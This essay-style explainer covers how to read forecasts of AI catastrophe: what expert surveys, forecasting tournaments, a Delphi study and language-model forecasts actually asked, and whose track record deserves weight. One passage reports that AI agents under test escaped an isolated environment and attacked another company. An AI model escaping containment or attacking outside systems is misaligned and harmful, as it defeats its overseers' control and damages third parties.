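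Using 10% for every forecaster is a simplification, because learning that a model is wrong usually suggests which way it was wrong. Suppose someone says 0.1% because they are sure that developers will notice dangerous behaviour early and correct it. If they are wrong, the most likely reason is that developers don't notice it or can't correct it, and the risk is then higher than it would seem to someone who had never considered the matter. Someone who says 95% because they think AI goals are nearly impossible to control should expect, if they are wrong, that control is easier than they thought. Their estimate for the case where their model is wrong could reasonably be lower than the optimist's.

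Carlsmith already tried, in his premises, to allow for two general doubts: that such specific pictures of the future are usually wrong, and that most of the people he discusses AI with are unusually worried about it. Someone who discounts his 5% again for those reasons counts them twice.

The same thing can happen when the probability used if the model is wrong comes from other people. Their forecasts are a sensible source if they don't rest on the same model. Suppose the forecaster with the 95% model takes the figure of 10% from an expert survey and arrives at 61%. Later, to respect expert opinion, they average their 61% with the survey's 10% and get about 35%. This puts 70% of the weight on the survey and only 30% on their model, though they may believe they have weighted their own view and the experts' equally.

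## Finding expert forecasts of AI catastrophe and reading what they asked

The survey figure of 10% in that last example could be a real one. In December 2024, AI researchers gave a median probability of 10% that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. But someone looking for expert opinion in 2026 will also find medians of 0.38%, 3%, 5% and 12%, along with a panel whose members gave one kind of AI catastrophe an average chance of more than 20% within five years. Some of this disagreement is real, but most of these people were also answering different questions. Anyone who wants to use such a forecast should first find out:

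- what event it is about, such as extinction, a loss of control, or a certain number of deaths
- the date by which the event has to happen
- whether the forecast assumes anything, such as fast progress in AI or no new safety measures
- who answered, and how the organisers found them
- what share of the people invited took part
- whether the result is a mean, a median or something else
- when people answered, which may be long before publication

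### Where the main figures come from

The 10% comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It writes to everyone it can reach who has recently published at six leading AI venues. For the fourth survey, it sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies (about 10%), according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio. It analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The researchers answered in December 2024, but the results weren't published until September 2026. On the general question about extinction and disempowerment, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

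That question has three versions, and each respondent sees one at random. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives the wording from the 2023 survey, which the group keeps almost identical from year to year. All three versions ask for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the first, general version, the cause is "future AI advances". In the second, it is "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Neither has a deadline. The third version adds "within the next 100 years" to the general one.

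The Forecasting Research Institute produced three other sets of figures. The first comes from its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes how 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts alone, then in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. Because the institute couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, it offered prizes for accuracy on short-range questions, for predicting other participants' forecasts, and for good written arguments. The AI experts gave a median of 3% for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 and 12% for a global catastrophe caused by AI. The superforecasters' medians were 0.38% and 2.13%.

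The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts new questions to AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every few months. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth wave of questions, from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe directly caused by AI at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

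In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began asking language models much the same question. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard that reports the forecasts of four leading models and their unweighted median. At launch the models were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. On 10 September their median forecast was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100.

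The highest figures come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and then revise their answers. For each of 24 risks from AI, the experts divided 100% probability among five levels of harm over the next five years. Assuming that governments and companies took no further measures against AI risks, the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of reaching the top level, labelled catastrophic.

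| Forecast | Who answered, and when | Event | Deadline | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Impacts, fourth survey | 1,580 AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| XPT | AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Median 3% |
| XPT | Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| XPT | AI experts, 2022 | Global catastrophe caused by AI | 2100 | Median 12% |
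| XPT | Superforecasters, 2022 | Global catastrophe caused by AI | 2100 | Median 2.13% |
| LEAP, wave 9 | AI experts, May to June 2026 | Global catastrophe caused by AI | 2030, 2050, 2100 | Medians 0.3%, 2%, 5% |
| LEAP, if progress is slow | The same | The same | 2030, 2050, 2100 | Medians 0.08%, 1%, 2% |
| LEAP, if progress is rapid | The same | The same | 2030, 2050, 2100 | Medians 1%, 5%, 10% |
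| AIRO | Four language models, September 2026 | Global catastrophe caused by AI | 2030, 2050, 2100 | Medians 0.47%, 6%, 12.3% |
| Delphi study, no further measures | 272 experts, late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | Late 2030 | Means of at least 10% for 18 of 24 risks; highest 21.5% |

### How bad the event has to be

The Delphi study's experts gave a 21.5% chance that AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, would cause catastrophic harm by late 2030. LEAP's experts gave 0.3% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. The first figure is about 70 times the second, mostly because the two groups defined catastrophe differently. LEAP's threshold is 10% of humanity, which is more than 800 million people. The Delphi threshold is one million deaths or $100 billion of damage, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost. Because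 damage alone is enough, the probabilities of catastrophic environmental harm and unemployment could both stay above 10% even when the experts assumed that governments and companies would make sensible, affordable efforts to reduce the risks.

Forecasts of AI catastrophe depend heavily on the threshold used. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, but only a 2% chance that it would kill more than 10% of humanity by then. The superforecasters on the panel gave 70% for the smaller event, so people who think extinction unlikely can still expect serious accidents.

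Saeri and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their scale, which also counts harms that have no price or death toll, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Two experts who gave the same percentage may therefore have imagined very different disasters. The 24 risks also overlap, since an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapons risk. Because the risks aren't independent, it would be wrong to combine 18 of them at 10% each into an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. The individual figures imply only that the average expert's probability of at least one catastrophe should be no lower than 21.5%, the largest of them.

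AI Impacts' event is the closest of the five to existential catastrophe, because it includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. But nobody knows how much of the 10% is for extinction. AI Impacts suspects that the share is low, since some respondents commented on other dangers. A newspaper that reports a 10% risk of extinction from this survey has therefore misreported it. The forecasts of global catastrophe, by contrast, leave out disempowerment without mass deaths. The institute asks AIRO's models about disempowerment separately.

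### Deadlines and assumptions about progress

Forecasts for several dates show when people expect the danger to be greatest. The medians of LEAP's experts rise by about 0.07 percentage points a year until the end of 2030, 0.09 a year from then until 2050 and 0.06 a year after that, which is close to a constant annual risk. AIRO's medians rise by 0.11 points a year until 2030, 0.28 a year from then until 2050 and 0.13 a year for the rest of the century, so nearly half of the models' total risk falls in the two decades after 2030. Someone who expects AI to become extremely powerful by about 2035 might find it strange that the experts' annual risk changes so little.

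This may be because many of the experts expect slower progress. They also forecast the risk under two assumptions about AI in 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute summarises the difference as roughly a fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the risk by 2030 increases more than twelvefold, from 0.08% to 1%. In their written comments, both optimists and pessimists said fast progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt.

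These conditional forecasts help separate disagreement about how fast AI will improve from disagreement about how dangerous rapid progress would be. Suppose someone is nearly certain that progress will be rapid and puts the risk of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. That is four times the 5% that LEAP's experts gave overall, but only twice the 10% they gave for a world in which progress is rapid. So only a factor of two comes from disagreement about how dangerous such a world would be. The rest comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve, a question with its own evidence.

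AIRO includes a finer version of the same test. The models forecast the best AI system's score on an index of general capability in March 2027. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. That would raise the median from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

### Who answered, and who didn't

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard University event on AI risk answered a question adapted from AI Impacts' general one. Before the event, their mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the AI researchers who had answered in 2023. Much of the gap probably arose because people who spend an evening on AI risk tend to be worried about it already. Other differences may also have contributed, since the audience chose from ranges instead of writing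 a number, the organisers had added a few words to the question, and AI had advanced in the two years between the surveys.

AI Impacts tries to avoid this by inviting everyone on a list and not mentioning risk in the invitation. About nine in ten of the researchers it contacted for the fourth survey still didn't reply, and they may hold different views. There is some good evidence that worried people don't dominate the replies. In 2023, researchers who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else. Only about 10% of respondents said the subject was a particular interest. AI Impacts also found that people who had been undergraduates in Asia replied less often than average and gave higher estimates, which would make the published figure slightly too low.

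This makes it implausible that a few activists produced the result, but the people who ignored the invitation may still disagree with those who accepted it. Even a modest difference between the two groups could change the 2024 median. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. If only 40% of the people who didn't reply would have given a probability that high, the share among everyone invited would be about 41%, and the median would be below 10%. Portfolio reports that the invitation list itself probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws on.

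The date of a forecast matters too. In July 2026, according to SMARTmania's Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, AI agents OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. LEAP's experts had answered a month earlier and AI Impacts' researchers a year and a half earlier, while AIRO's models answered in September. The incident doesn't necessarily explain AIRO's higher figures, since language models and human experts differ in many other ways. But if it was important evidence, the human experts' forecasts don't take it into account.

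### Means, medians and round numbers

If nine people say 2% and one says 90%, the median is 2% and the mean is 10.8%. Answers to surveys about AI risk are similarly skewed. In 2023, researchers' answers to AI Impacts' general question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Comparing one survey's mean with another's median can therefore show a threefold difference between two groups with identical views. The Delphi study's probabilities are means, which is another reason not to compare them with LEAP's medians.

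Medians can exaggerate small shifts in opinion because people answer in round numbers. The median for AI Impacts' general question doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. In 2024, 51% of respondents answered 10% or above, so the median would have been 5% again if a couple of people in every hundred had chosen 5% instead of 10%. Researchers probably became somewhat more worried, but by less than the doubling of the median suggests.

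A median of four forecasts can also hide an outlier. The forecasts from AIRO's models for a catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. That median is the average of the middle two forecasts, so both must have been between 4.5% and 7.5%. Three of the models therefore roughly agreed, while Opus 5's forecast was at most a third of any of the others. The mean of the four would be 5.25%.

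### How the wording changes the answer

The XPT's organisers also surveyed members of the public, and got very different answers depending on how they asked. They showed one group the odds of some rare events, such as 1 in 300,000 for death by lightning, then had them answer in the form "1 in X" instead of as a percentage. This group's probabilities of extinction were nearly six orders of magnitude lower. A drop of six orders of magnitude would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

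This raises the worry that percentages in expert surveys are meaningless, and that a researcher who writes 5% may just mean "very unlikely". AI Impacts replies that a researcher who believed the chance was one in a million and wanted to write a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many of its respondents also gave much higher figures, and it would be odd if the people who wrote 20% meant it and the people who wrote 5% didn't. These are good points about researchers who work with numbers all day, but they don't show which of the public's answers was better. Asking for a percentage makes 1% feel like the smallest reasonable answer, and mentioning lightning makes 1 in 300,000 feel like the natural place to start. The organisers also changed the examples and the format together, so nobody can tell which caused the drop.

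Wording affects researchers' answers too. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the general question and the 100-year question both had medians of 5%, but the question about an inability to control AI had a median of 10%. The general question's median should be at least as high, because any extinction that results from people failing to control advanced AI is also one that AI advances caused. Different people answered each version, so no individual gave inconsistent answers, but the pattern looks like the conjunction fallacy again, with loss of control as the detail that makes the catastrophe easier to believe.

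Researchers' forecasts of when AI will arrive differ by decades depending on whether the question is about tasks or occupations. In the fourth survey, Portfolio reports, they gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. An occupation seems to consist only of tasks, and AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. The gap was even wider in 2023, at more than 69 years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). If the same community's answers to two nearly equivalent questions can differ by half a century, a difference of five percentage points between two surveys about catastrophe doesn't need much explanation.

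Asking people what worries them most is different from asking how likely they think extinction is. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This doesn't conflict with the AI Impacts result, because a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about fake videos, which are already here.

Even the organisers of a survey can misread its questions. In *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. It corrected the report after a reader objected that the experts hadn't forecast this. The question had asked what share of the panel would later choose the rapid scenario as the best description of what had happened. An expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks everyone will agree on whether it happened,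 would answer 23%. So would an expert who is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid. Readers therefore can't use the 23% to weight LEAP's forecasts conditional on rapid progress, and need their own probability of rapid progress to do so.

### Which figures to compare

LEAP and AIRO are the closest match in the table, because both give medians for almost the same event and the same dates, from within four months of each other. The language models' probability was three times the experts' for 2050 and about two and a half times for 2100, so there seems to be a real difference between these forecasts. The XPT's figures for global catastrophe can also be compared with them, with some care about dates. The fall from 12% among the XPT's AI experts to 5% among LEAP's doesn't show that experts have become less worried since 2022, because the two groups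 were different people. It does show how much an expert median can depend on which experts an organiser recruits.

AI Impacts' figures are most comparable with other answers to the same question. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the general version, word for word. Their median answer was 10.0%, the same as the researchers' in 2024, and the middle 90% of answers were between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models' answers varied far less than the researchers' did. That may be partly because the models were repeating what people had written, since 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. AIRO's 12.3% doesn't support this 10%, because it is for mass deaths by 2100, while the 10% is for extinction or disempowerment at any time.

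Forecasts of different events can still be usefully compared if one event includes the other. If AI causes extinction by 2100, it has also caused extinction or disempowerment at some point, so a consistent person gives the first a probability no higher than the second. The same applies to a group's median if the same people answer both questions. AI Impacts' 10% could therefore come from a group that would give well under 10% for extinction by 2100, so the gap between it and the XPT experts' 3% doesn't measure how much the two groups disagree. Quoting the 3% alone is also misleading. Saeri and colleagues write that the tournament's forecasters put extinction from AI at roughly 3%, but that was the AI experts' median. The superforecasters, more than half of the participants, had a median of 0.38%.

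Anyone who converts a forecast of one event into a forecast of another makes an extra assumption and should state it. For example, LEAP's forecast for a global catastrophe by 2100 is 5%. In the XPT, the median for extinction was 25% of the median for global catastrophe among AI experts and 18% among superforecasters. If those proportions held for LEAP's experts, their 5% would imply about a 1% chance of extinction. Adding an illustrative 2% for permanent disempowerment without extinction brings the total for existential catastrophe to about 3%. This conversion widens the gap between LEAP's forecast and AI Impacts' 10% from a factor of two to more than three. Part of the remaining gap is due to AI Impacts setting no deadline.

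## Judging whose forecasts deserve weight

In the XPT, the median AI expert thought extinction from AI about eight times as likely as the median superforecaster did. Anyone combining the two estimates has to decide how much weight to give each. The best guide would be a record of past forecasts of AI catastrophes, but no such catastrophe has happened yet. Credentials don't settle the question either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about the risks. The remaining evidence is indirect, such as how well a group has forecast shorter-range questions about AI, whether its members ever learn that they were wrong, and why they joined the group.

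### What the XPT's forecasters got right and wrong

The XPT also included questions about the near future, partly so that its organisers could check whether accurate forecasters held particular views about extinction. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known, including some on AI, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results.

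Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

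Four of the questions were about the performance of AI systems. Three involved the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The fourth was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual results.

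| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, superforecasters especially. By Bayes' theorem, this is evidence about whom to trust on the speed of AI progress. The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, and the ratios for all four results multiply to about 65. The four results aren't independent, though, because anyone who expected AI to improve slowly would have missed all of them for the same reason. Someone who had trusted the groups equally therefore shouldn't now favour the experts by 65 to 1. If the four results count as one observation of average strength, the odds are a little under 3 to 1.

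The experts also expected more progress in climate technology than the superforecasters did, and there the experts were less accurate. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the experts' median was 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters' was 0.32, but the actual figure was 0.01. Perhaps experts tend to expect a lot from the technology they work on, which makes them look perceptive when it happens to do well.

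AI experts have not always predicted AI progress better than other forecasters. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes two contests in which Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, asked forecasters to predict benchmark scores. The forecasters guessed too low in 2021 and again in the contest for 2023, and the experts' guesses for 2023 were even lower.

The XPT does support pooling. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, roughly the difference between the 50th and the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, though not that it beat extending the trend. But on AI progress, nearly everyone guessed too low, so the median did too. A median helps when some people guess too high and others too low, but recruiting another hundred similar people would not have corrected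 an error that most of them shared.

The institute also found no link between short-range accuracy and beliefs about long-range risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate people in this tournament didn't tend to give lower or higher estimates than the others, so their accuracy doesn't make the superforecasters' 0.38% more credible. However, the finding is weaker than it sounds, because it rests on only 38 questions. According to Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, it takes about 100 to distinguish skilled forecasters from lucky ones. With 38, luck accounts for much of each person's score and could hide a real correlation. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

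### Forecasters who expected rapid progress

More recent experts have made the same mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports on LEAP's fourth wave, from late 2025. The median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 had already reached 33% by the time the institute published the results, and the institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. One reader replied that the set contained just 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that four earlier models had solved three different ones between them. The median forecast for 2026 was therefore too low, but only by about three problems.

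A group with a detailed model made the opposite mistake and expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI automating the work of programmers and then reaching superintelligence during 2027. Its authors include Kokotajlo and Lifland, who gave two of the highest estimates among Carlsmith's reviewers. The group checked its predictions for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and concluded that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

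The errors varied by subject. The scenario predicted that AI systems would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. It predicted annualised revenue of $18 billion for the leading company, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. The overall grade also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the authors averaged by category instead and got 58% to 66%. They deserve credit for preferring the less flattering figure, though it would have been better for someone else to do the grading.

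The detailed model at least expected rapid progress, but its record isn't directly comparable with the XPT's. Its graded predictions looked less than nine months ahead, while the XPT's forecasters were looking about three years ahead, before ChatGPT's release. Errors in a scenario also have more time to build up in later years. Ajeya Cotra's model of AI timelines is an example. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quoted an assessment by the blogger Scott Alexander, who found that Cotra had been close on spending and the price of computing. Her model still went badly wrong, because it assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year and they improved by about 200%.

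A third group came closest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey by AI Digest of 421 people, recruited mainly through X and AI Digest's monthly newsletter. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the result was 40.7%. They were slightly too high on SWE-bench Verified (88% against 80.9%) and too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test (62% against 82%). Most expected AI to surpass human workers within about 15 years, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

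A group that was worried about catastrophe forecast AI progress well in 2025, while less worried groups have repeatedly underestimated it. These track records deserve some weight, but only as evidence about the speed of progress.

### Why accuracy about capabilities isn't accuracy about catastrophe

In the AI Digest survey, the same people who did well at forecasting benchmarks did worse on the effects of AI in the world. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the total was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its assessment of the risk that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons from medium to high. It did, though a single event that happens after a 30% forecast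 doesn't show much. If skill at forecasting benchmarks doesn't fully carry over to forecasting next year's revenue, there is little reason to assume that it carries over to forecasting human extinction.

People can also agree on how fast benchmark scores will rise but disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Erdil could expect the same benchmark progress as Lifland, because he thinks benchmarks are weaker evidence of how close AI is to doing everything people can do. In the survey, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. If a year of benchmark results can't show which of these groups forecasts better, it can't do so for people who agree about timelines but disagree about whether AI systems will seek power.

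Carlsmith's premises show how much capability forecasts could matter. Only the first, that the relevant systems become possible by 2070, is purely about capabilities. Raising it from his 65% to certainty would increase his total from 5.1% to 7.9%. The rest of the gap between Carlsmith and Lifland, who gave 30%, comes from the later premises, mainly those about building safe systems and about whether people could contain a disaster. Scores on mathematics problems have almost no bearing on either. One reader remarked that *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* could grade claims about benchmarks and revenue but not claims about whether an AI system shares its developers' goals, because nobody can mark those wrong until a failure occurs.

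It is still reasonable to use the record to correct a group's forecasts, but only where the group has been wrong. LEAP's experts gave a 5% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 overall, and 10% if progress is rapid. Someone who concludes from the evidence above that the experts underestimate the speed of progress can move from 5% towards 10%. To go beyond 10%, that person would have to think the experts also misjudge how dangerous rapid progress would be, and no resolved question has tested that.

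### Old predictions and the need for feedback

Another approach, drawn from research on expert judgement, is to ask whether people can learn to do a task well. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) summarised the conditions that favour good judgement, including repeated tasks, predictable problems, objective ways of analysing them and, above all, quick feedback. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, but someone who predicted in 1970 that human-level AI would arrive in 2000 had to wait 30 years to learn from the mistake.

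Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. The predictions often differed by fifty years, and the most common was that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away. The paper's best-known claim was that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, so expertise added nothing.

That claim rests on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the data had no column recording who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column showing whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of, for example, a model or an argument. Several people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, therefore appeared as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. When Armstrong regrouped the predictions by profession, the groups differed clearly. Among people working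 specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead and 8% more than 75 years ahead. For other AI researchers the figures were 27% and 23%, and for people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists they were 13% and 50%.

These differences don't show that anyone was right, and each group is small. But the argument about feedback still applies to every group with an opinion on AI catastrophe. Superforecasters have had plenty of feedback, but on other questions. AI researchers get feedback about what their systems can do. Researchers who test AI systems for deception or resistance to control get feedback that is closer to the subject, though only about systems too weak to cause a catastrophe. People forecasting disasters also have no regular trend to extend. The survey paper *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives a reason to be more hopeful about forecasts of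 progress itself, which is that long-run improvement in many technologies is remarkably regular even though individual breakthroughs are unpredictable.

### Who joins the panel

The differences in Armstrong's regrouped data are what we would expect if people chose their work partly based on their beliefs. AI Impacts lists this as a known bias in predictions of AI progress, since people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to become AI researchers. The same must happen in AI safety, since people who think the risk is tiny have little reason to work on it.

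A made-up example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose 1,000 people study the arguments for AI risk, and 100 find them convincing. Half of the convinced people go on to work on AI safety, along with 2% of the others. The field then has 50 convinced members and 18 unconvinced ones. If surveyed, 74% of these specialists would say they believe the arguments, although only 10% of all the people who studied them do.

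Agreement among specialists is therefore weaker evidence than it would be in a field that people join for unrelated reasons. The specialists may still be right, since the 100 may have been the ones who understood the arguments best, and people in the field learn things that outsiders don't know. It helps to find people who studied the question because somebody asked or paid them to. The XPT's superforecasters, many of whom had no prior interest in AI, come close to this, and their estimates were low.

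Selection affects superforecasters as well. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that they are about 1.5% of the people who volunteered for forecasting tournaments, and that organisers identify them purely by their scores on unusually clear-cut questions. Most things stay the same from one month to the next, so these tournaments favour people who start from past frequencies and adjust cautiously. This habit works very well for most subjects, and it may explain why superforecasters were less accurate than experts on AI but more accurate on climate technology.

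Scott Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Astral Codex Ten) describes two explanations for why forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. The first is that AI capabilities rise together, so years of wrong forecasts amount to a single piece of bad luck, and the usual methods will do better in future. The second is that, for AI, the methods that usually work best do worse than reasoning from a big idea, such as that training larger models brings steady gains. The second explanation looks more likely each year forecasters repeat the error, because those who were merely unlucky in 2022 should have corrected themselves by 2025.

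How far ahead a record reaches also matters. The Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. The year 2100, however, is about 90 times as far away as 300 days.

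### Paying people to predict one another

The XPT's prizes for predicting other participants' forecasts used a method called reciprocal scoring. In its simplest form, two groups each try to predict the other's median forecast, and the people who come closest win. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects the other group to aim for accuracy, their best guess about its median is the most accurate answer they can find, so they have a reason to think hard about the question itself.

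In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested this on questions whose outcomes could be checked. They randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to an ordinary proper score based on what happened. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group. So the method can get people to make an effort without waiting for the outcome.

Reciprocal scoring can't reward someone for knowing better than the other group. Suppose the payment falls with (r−m)², where r is a person's forecast and m is the other group's median. The best r is then whatever value they expect m to have. A researcher who believes that the risk is 40%, but expects superforecasters to say 1%, earns most by writing 1%. On the Olympiad question, someone who gave the gold medal a 50% chance in 2022 would have lost money under reciprocal scoring, because the median was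 only a few percent, but would have done better than nearly everyone under a score based on the outcome.

The method also rewards people for agreeing on a conventional answer. If a well-known survey has reported 10%, both groups can safely say 10%, whether or not anyone believes it. Reciprocal scores are therefore useful for spotting people who are careless or don't understand the other side, but a high score isn't evidence that the group's shared view is true. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose using such scores alongside ordinary accuracy scores, and the case for doing so doesn't depend on gains beyond a planning horizon of one to five years.

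### Individuals, crowds and language models

Comparisons between forecasters often set a crowd against one person. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* compared single language models with the median of many superforecasters. A reader objected that part of the superforecasters' advantage might come from being a crowd, since taking a median was worth about a standard deviation in the XPT. The same problem arises in disputes about AI risk. The superforecasters' 0.38% is a median of dozens of forecasts, whereas Carlsmith's 5% or Kokotajlo's 65% is one person's forecast, with all of that person's errors left in. The fair comparison is between the median superforecaster and the median of a group of specialists.

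The article was about ForecastBench, the institute's test of how well language models forecast real events. At that point the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters. The gap closed quickly, and in July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A test of whether the best system, from the company Cassi AI, was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data fit equal accuracy well but would also fit a modest difference in either direction.

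Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters had forecast in July 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, whereas they normally work in teams and revise. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges that its human comparison is old and plans a new one. Good Judgment also suspected that AI systems were copying the market prices shown with about half of the questions. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked 527 sets of forecasts and found that 442 were clearly less accurate than the market price. None was clearly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, but the superforecasters had seen the prices too, and their score rests on only 57 resolved market questions.

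Other contests support the institute's result. An AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition, in September 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in a separate Metaculus contest that summer, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, which is indistinguishable from a tie. A year earlier the professionals had led by about 20 points. AI systems and professional forecasters now seem roughly equal on short-range questions.

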